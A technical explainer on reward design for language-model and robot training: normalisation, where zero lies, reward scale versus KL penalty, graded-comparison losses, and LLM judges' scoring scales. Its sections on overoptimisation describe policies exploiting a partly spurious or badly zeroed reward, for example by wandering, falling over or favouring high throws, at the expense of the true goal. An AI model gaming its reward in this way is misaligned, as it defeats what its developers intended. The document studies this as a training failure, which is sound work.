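Normalising rewards during training can also change what the policy prioritises. Some methods for language models generate several responses to a prompt, subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose three of four responses have the same reward and the fourth has a higher one. The fourth's normalised reward is +1.73 and the others' is −0.58, whether the original gap was 0.1 or 10. A minor improvement in style on one prompt then counts as much as correcting a dangerous error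 on another. If a designer has paid people to judge how large an improvement is, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation discards much of that information.

### When attempts can end early

When attempts vary in length, adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the task. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so it takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to each step's reward, making it +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. The two rewards can't be distinguished by comparing total reward between clips of equal length.

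Ratings come with numbers, but the position of zero is usually an accident of how the labels were coded. Suppose a person rates every step of a robot's walk on a five-label scale from "very bad" to "very good". The robot can reach its destination in 10 "fair" steps, wander about for 100 "bad" steps, or fall over on its first step, which is rated "very bad" and ends the attempt.

| Codes for the five labels | Reach the destination | Wander | Fall over | The robot learns to |
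|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30 | 200 | 1 | wander |
| −2 to 2 | 0 | −100 | −2 | reach the destination |
| −4 to 0 | −20 | −300 | −4 | fall over |

All three codings have the same order and the same equal steps, but they reward different behaviour. Under the first, the learner gets more reward by prolonging even bad behaviour. Under the last, it gets more by ending immediately than by giving a fair performance.

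A bonus for success prevents this only if the constant added to each step's reward is small enough. Suppose reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the attempt after 10 steps, while a robot that avoids the goal continues for 100 steps. If the constant is above 50/90, or about 0.56 points per step, the robot earns more by avoiding the goal.

Designers often make every attempt last equally long, which Knox and colleagues suggest may be partly a response to this problem. In their experiments on tasks that could end early, the model based on total reward performed catastrophically without a correction. Regret judgements don't have this problem, because a change in the constant that alters which actions are best also alters which clips people should prefer.

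Another solution is to ask people where zero lies. Wellbeing researchers need the same information when a policy affects both how well and how long people live. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and Kaiser call the point on a wellbeing scale equivalent to non-existence the neutral point. They say that evidence about it is critically scarce. For a robot, the corresponding question is whether stopping would have been better than continuing as it did. If people would rather see the robot stop than take another "bad" step, but prefer a "fair" step to stopping, zero belongs between those two labels.

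The problem doesn't arise when a language model gets one reward for each complete response, because every response then receives the constant exactly once. It returns if the developer rewards each word or each step of a longer task.

### How large the reward is

Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy if reward is all that counts. But developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so training maximises

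average reward − β × KL divergence

Multiplying the reward by c gives c × average reward − β × KL divergence. Dividing the whole expression by c doesn't change which policy is best, and leaves

average reward − (β/c) × KL divergence

Multiplying the reward by c therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty by c. The same applies to any fixed penalty used alongside the learned reward, such as one for the energy a robot uses. If the codes 1 to 5 become 10 to 50, the robot will use ten times as much energy for the same improvement in its rating.

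Careful annotators answer more consistently than careless ones, which makes the fitted rewards larger, so the same penalty weight β restrains the policy less. This seems reasonable, because consistent answers deserve more trust. But fitted rewards can also grow very large when a small data set happens to contain no mistakes, so the penalty may be weakest when the developer has little evidence.

#### Larger rewards also enlarge the mistakes

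The size of the reward matters more when the reward is partly wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a reward with a true part and a spurious part. Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward, so the spurious part shifts the policy along with the true part. In one of the paper's examples, training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

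To see how this happens, suppose that 10% of the throwing robot's starting throws are accurate, 1% are high and inaccurate, and 89% are ordinary. The true reward is 1 for accurate throws and 0 for the rest, but high throws have a learned reward of 1.5 because people like high arcs. With β = 1, the ideal results of training are as follows.

| Learned reward multiplied by | Accurate | High | Ordinary |
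|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 23% | 4% | 74% |
| 4 | 53% | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 6% | 94% | under 0.1% |

As the multiplier increases, the robot at first becomes more accurate, because accurate throws are common enough to benefit from the reward before high throws do. At the largest multiplier, it throws less accurately than it did before training. The learned reward is equally wrong in every row, and only its size relative to the penalty changes.

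*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this kind of decline in language models. A "gold-standard" reward model replaced people in labelling the training data for other reward models. The researchers set the gold-standard score to zero for the initial policy and tracked how it changed as the policy trained on a learned reward. They found formulas that predict the score from the KL divergence between the trained and initial policies, with coefficients that change smoothly with the size of the learned reward model.

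The same KL divergence can correspond to different degrees of reward exploitation, depending on the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning moved further from the starting policy than best-of-N sampling did for the same improvement or decline, although the relationship between the learned score and the gold-standard score was similar for both. A limit on KL divergence that suits one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for the other.

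A developer can at least remove accidental differences in the size of the scores by rescaling each new reward model so that its scores have the same standard deviation on a fixed set of responses. The developer can then choose β by having people judge the resulting policies. Rescaling by one number for the whole set preserves the relative sizes of improvements on different prompts, whereas dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation does not.

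## How are graded comparisons used to train language models?

When annotators say that one response is "slightly better" than another, a developer has to turn those words into something a reward model can learn from. The published projects did this in different ways, mostly with hand-picked numbers.

### What annotators were asked

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta's annotators rated the response they preferred as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model only on comparisons with the top two grades and merged those grades into one, so the training data didn't distinguish stronger preferences from weaker ones.

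HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public data sets from Nvidia, grade comparisons on seven levels, from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). Annotators for HelpSteer2 had to pick one response as better, so its zeros probably come from averaging several people's judgements. If so, a label in this set summarises several answers, whereas the ordered logit describes a single answer.

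Apple's researchers used graded preferences too, and converted each grade into a probability.

### Three losses with fixed numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues describe the three common ways to use a grade. Plain Bradley-Terry training ignores the grade and minimises −log L(d), where d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and L is the logistic function.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Numbers, from the strongest grade down |
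|---|---|---|
| Margin (Llama 2) | −log L(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weight (HelpSteer2) | −w log L(d) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label (Apple) | −p log L(d) − (1 − p) log L(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin sets a soft minimum for the gap. A "significantly better" response must lead by 3 for the loss to fall to what plain training gives for a tie. There is no maximum, so a "slightly better" response can lead by 10 without penalty. The margins are in the same unit as the reward, where a lead of 3 means that about 95% of judges would prefer the leading response.

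Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times with a weight of 1. If nobody contradicts the label, the best gap is unlimited in both cases, so the grade determines how much the pair influences training but not how large its gap should be.

Only the soft-label loss, used in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, gives each grade a target for the gap between the two responses' rewards. With Apple's numbers, the target gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

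The next table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap when the model predicts a gap of 1. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap. The last column uses an ordered logit with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Label | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Better | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
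| Negligibly better | 0.27 | – | −0.08 | – |

On a "slightly better" pair, the methods differ more sharply when the predicted gap is 4. The margin and the weight still widen the gap, with forces of 0.05 and 0.02. The soft label and the ordered logit narrow it, with forces of 0.23 and 0.89.

When annotators contradict each other, the choice of loss can determine which response gets the higher reward. The table shows the best-fitting value of response A's reward minus response B's, given many judgements of the same pair.

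| Judgements | Plain Bradley-Terry | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% say A is significantly better, 10% say B is | 2.20 | 5.08 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| 60% say A is slightly better, 40% say B is significantly better | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.12 |

In the first row, the margin more than doubles the learned difference, which weakens the effect of any fixed penalty used alongside the reward. In the second row, plain training and the margin produce a reward that favors the majority's preference, while the weight and the soft label produce one that favors the minority's strong preference. A developer may want either result, and the choice of loss determines which one they get.

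### Learned thresholds against fixed numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to choose these numbers, and that a developer has to choose them again whenever the grades change. They instead apply an ordered logit to the reward difference and learn the thresholds from the data. They tested this on three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B), training each on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3.

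The table shows percentage accuracy in picking the better response, averaged over the categories of two benchmarks. RM-Bench compares three good responses to each prompt with three bad ones. The ordered logit in the table is the symmetric version, the most successful of the paper's three methods.

| Base model and training data | RewardBench: best fixed loss | RewardBench: ordered logit | RM-Bench: best fixed loss | RM-Bench: ordered logit |
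|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 (margin) | 84.3 | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 80.0 (weight) | 77.9 | 63.0 (weight) | 64.7 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 80.7 (soft label) | 76.8 | 62.7 (soft label) | 63.7 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 80.5 (soft label) | 80.7 | 67.3 (weight) | 67.6 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 75.6 (weight) | 74.9 | 62.0 (margin) | 60.1 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 73.0 (weight) | 76.4 | 60.9 (margin) | 61.5 |

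The ordered logit beats the best fixed loss in 7 of the 12 comparisons, with an average lead of only 0.2 percentage points. This is a hard test, because a developer wouldn't know beforehand which fixed loss would do best. Compared with a single fixed loss used throughout, the ordered logit leads the weight loss by 1.8 points, the margin loss by 2.0 and the soft-label loss by 4.3.

The other two ordinal methods don't share this advantage. Averaged over all 12 comparisons, the ordered logit with asymmetric thresholds scores 67.6 and the objective that treats every threshold as a separate yes-or-no question scores 68.0, both below the margin (69.1) and the weight (69.4). Learned thresholds therefore beat hand-picked numbers only when the symmetry assumption is added.

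Each result comes from a single training run. The ordered logit also has its own hand-picked setting, the penalty λ on the thresholds, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and the data. When the penalty was small, the thresholds jumped during training, and the researchers excluded versions of the model saved during those jumps because their rewards were unstable.

#### Predicting the strength of a preference

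A model with thresholds can also predict the grade itself. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordered logit predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. It came within one level on 95.7% of the HelpSteer2 training pairs, so much of its accuracy there didn't carry over to new pairs. The paper's introduction reports about 85% within one level, but that figure comes from HelpSteer3 validation data.

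Afsharrad and colleagues then tried training with a fixed loss and fitting thresholds afterwards, but this did much worse.

| Method | Exact level | Within one level | Within one level, training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 69.3% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 77.8% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
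| Ordered logit, thresholds learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 95.7% |

The researchers conclude that joint training is essential, but two of the three rivals are exactly right less often than a random guess among the seven levels (14.3%), which suggests a problem with the fitting procedure. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same pairs the reward model had trained on. A model that has partly memorised those pairs gives them larger reward differences than it gives new pairs, so the thresholds end up too far apart for new data. Fitting them to held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

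#### Smaller mistakes or a smaller unit?

When a reward model ranks a pair of responses wrongly, the size of the error is how much higher it scores the worse response. Afsharrad and colleagues report that errors on RewardBench averaged 3.83 with plain Bradley-Terry training and 0.50 with the ordered logit, a reduction of 87%. They take this to mean that their model is wrong only in ambiguous cases and with low confidence.

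The two average errors are on different scales, because only the ordered logit was trained with a penalty that keeps rewards small. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would lower its average error to 0.50 without changing any ranking. The largest errors are about 20 for plain training and 2.5 for the ordered logit. Their ratio of 8 is close to the ratio of the averages, as it would be if only the scale had changed. Showing that the errors became milder would require comparing them with the typical margin each model gives when it is right.

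The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the unit, fell by 35%, from 433 to 282, and this is better evidence for the method. However, these counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. Making 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, but in the main results the same kind of model exceeds that in only one of the benchmark's four categories.

#### Corrupted labels

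Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the ordered logit on HelpSteer2 with noise added to the labels. They either moved a share of the labels up or down by one level or replaced a share with random levels. The table shows the average RewardBench accuracy of the Llama model, which was 84.3% with the original labels.

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
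| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The first kind of damage moved each label up or down one level with equal probability. This is random error, though the researchers call it "systematic" and say the learned thresholds absorb it. A shift of one level can never turn a preference for A into a preference for B. An annotator who always grades one level too strongly, or who favours the first response, would introduce systematic error, but the test includes neither.

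Replacing a label at random often doesn't reverse the preference, because only three of the seven levels favour the opposite response. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of the preferences. The researchers didn't train any other method on the damaged labels, so the test doesn't show that the ordered logit tolerates errors better than a fixed loss.

The first column also gives a rough idea of how much such results vary. Accuracy is lowest with 75% of the labels moved and highest with all of them moved, though moving more labels should not improve accuracy. If this gap of nearly 4 points is mostly due to chance, many of the differences between the ordered logit and the fixed losses could be too.

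### A distribution over ratings

All of these methods give each response a single reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. These are the probabilities the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next word after the prompt and response, so the method needs no new output layer.

Training uses ordinary comparisons without grades. It maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other:

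P(A preferred to B) = the sum over all ratings s of P(A is rated s) × P(B is rated below s)

Suppose response A is equally likely to score 7 or 9, and response B is equally likely to score 5 or 8. A 7 beats B half the time and a 9 always does, so A wins with probability 0.75. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this calculation, in which every response's quality follows a bell-like curve of the same shape, called a Gumbel distribution.

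Moving some of A's probability from one rating to the next higher one raises A's chance of winning in proportion to how likely B is to have the lower of the two ratings. Training therefore pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1. The rewards can't grow without limit, but comparisons alone don't fix what a rating of 7 means.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also presents the spread of a response's score distribution as a measure of uncertainty and disagreement. But comparisons of a single pair can't show which response people disagree about. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the model can fit this perfectly by scoring B as 5 with certainty and A as 9 with 60% probability or 1 with 40%. It can fit equally well by scoring A as 5 with certainty and B as 1 with 60% probability or 9 with 40%. Only comparisons with other responses could distinguish between these two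 possibilities.

#### Adding "good", "normal" and "bad"

To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the researchers labelled each response "bad" (ratings 1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) or "good" (7 to 9). Their first version only rewarded the model for placing each response in the right band, so nothing pushed the two ratings further apart once both were in their bands. The final version, *region flooding tuning*, extends the rewarded combinations of ratings beyond the two bands, so raising the winner's rating or lowering the loser's earns a reward again. Training can also include pairs without quality labels.

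#### Results

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 130,000 pairs and averaged each model's accuracy over four benchmarks. Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74.2. Of the models they compared it with, the strongest, GPT-4o, scored 71.3 and the weakest scored 66.8, so the paper claims an improvement of 2.9% to 7.4%. Those models differ from theirs in base model and training data as well as in method. In a cleaner test, they trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks.

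Quality labels raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of questions with verifiable answers, but slightly lowered the overall average for three of the four model sizes. The researchers suspect that the labels, which came from an AI system with simple manual corrections, were the problem.

The quality labels helped more with calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When the researchers grouped the ratings into the three bands, the average mismatch was 26.7 percentage points for the untrained model, 10.6 after training on comparisons and 5.2 with quality labels added. This test favours the last model, because only that model had learned the bands, but a developer who wants to discard bad responses needs a model that does well on it.

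The new method was also compared with a margin loss on a role-playing task, for which people had labelled the quality of 31,000 examples. The table shows the results when training also included general comparisons.

| Method | Picks the better of two responses | Top-rated response is "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Distribution over ratings | 74.4% | 54.1% |
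| Distribution with quality labels | 75.8% | 55.8% |

The simple margin recovers most of the gain in choosing between two responses. The more elaborate method has a larger advantage when the model has to find a response that is good in absolute terms.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask an existing language model to grade responses in place of people, but the model's scores depend on the scale it is given. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), researchers had five models score the same texts and varied only the format, range or sign of the scale. After conversion to a common range, the scores shifted by about 0.10 on average, and roughly 20% of the texts changed category. The researchers also warn against using negative numbers for qualities such as toxicity, because these range from absent to intense.

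#### The range of grades

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which scoring range brings a model's scores closest to people's. They had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so each scale could in principle express the same judgements. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they differ in order, level or spread.

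| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the models against the average of the people | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Models against the six women | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| Models against the six men | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Agreement among the women | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Agreement among the men | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |

Li and colleagues recommend 0–5 as the best scale on average, but its difference from 0–100 is small, and it would be odd for 0–10 to be worse than both a shorter and a longer scale. The last two rows show that the men agreed less with each other on the 0–10 scale, while the women's agreement hardly changed. Part of the drop may therefore come from how a few of the six men used that scale and have little to do with the models.

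The best range also varied by task. The 0–5 scale worked best on four of the six benchmarks, 0–100 on judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 0–10 on open-ended questions. On the open-ended questions, agreement between models and people was at most 0.57, far below the pooled 0.85. Pooling very different tasks inflates the figure, because even a crude judge can tell a toxic text from a harmless one. Models were also less consistent with themselves on open-ended questions. When a model scored the same answers on all three scales, its scores agreed at 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.48 for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

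A larger comparison, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), found that no scoring range was best in every case. It tested 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 with small language models on tasks such as summaries and translations. Each range came out best in at least one of the 30 combinations of model and data set. Choosing the scoring method on one set of human-labelled examples worked better on new examples than always using 1–5 or 1–10. A developer with some human labels for the task should therefore test several ranges.

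#### The wording of the levels

A developer can describe each level in words or give the judge only a range of numbers. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, reports that the developers described every level so they would know what each score meant, although it cites studies suggesting that scales without descriptions may match human judgements more closely. While writing the descriptions, the developers found that for some criteria they couldn't define five distinct levels that even human experts could apply accurately, so they switched to two. Writing descriptions is therefore an easy way to check whether a scale has too many levels, whatever its effect on the scores.

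#### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

When a language model gives a response a score of 4, it has usually also assigned some probability to other scores. Suppose one response gets a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with 40%, and another gets a 4 with 60% and a 1 with 40%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 2.8, so keeping only the most likely score hides the difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason a model's scores contradict its own direct comparisons.

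*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used four models as judges and compared taking the average of a judge's score distribution with taking its most likely score. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, with ratings from 1 to 9, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties explain most of the difference. The most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's.

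A finer scale doesn't solve this. With 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, perhaps because the model tends to give a few round numbers. With average scores, accuracy fell to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama.

An average treats the steps between scores as equal, which ordinal labels don't guarantee. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that needs only the order. It picks the response that is more likely to score higher when one score for each is drawn at random from the judge's probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* maximises the same quantity in training. The rule's accuracy was 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, almost the same as the average's. The benefit therefore comes from using the whole distribution and hardly depends on equal steps.

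Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring often reduced accuracy. The explanation follows one line of argument, and the model then puts nearly all of its probability on a single score. Averaging over Llama's score probabilities gave an accuracy of 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without. This is a drawback for judges that always reason before they answer. Averaging over several separate explanations might restore some of the spread in the scores, but the researchers did not test this.

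Several models can also judge together. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to decide how much to trust each of six judges on each example, and combined the judges' probabilities before computing a score. The combined scores had an average rank correlation of 0.38 with human scores, compared with 0.30 when every judge counted equally. The best single judge reached 0.34, and the difference between that and the combined result could be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant after the researchers added six test settings to the original ten, but some settings share examples, so the evidence is weaker than sixteen independent settings would provide.

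#### Graded comparisons from a judge

A language model can also give graded comparisons. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to compare responses with two possible answers (A or B), three (adding a tie) or five (adding "much better" each way). They showed the model every pair in both orders, averaged the probabilities and checked how often the result favoured the response that people preferred.

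| Possible answers | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 77.1% |

This judge picked the winner less accurately when given more grades. The proof in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that finer labels help assumes unbiased labels, and here the extra options seem to have changed the judgement itself. The probabilities behind a two-way answer already give some indication of strength, since a judge can assign A a probability of 55% or 95%. A developer who wants graded labels from a language model can therefore ask the two-way question and derive the grade from the probabilities, after checking against human answers that 95% means a stronger preference than 55%.
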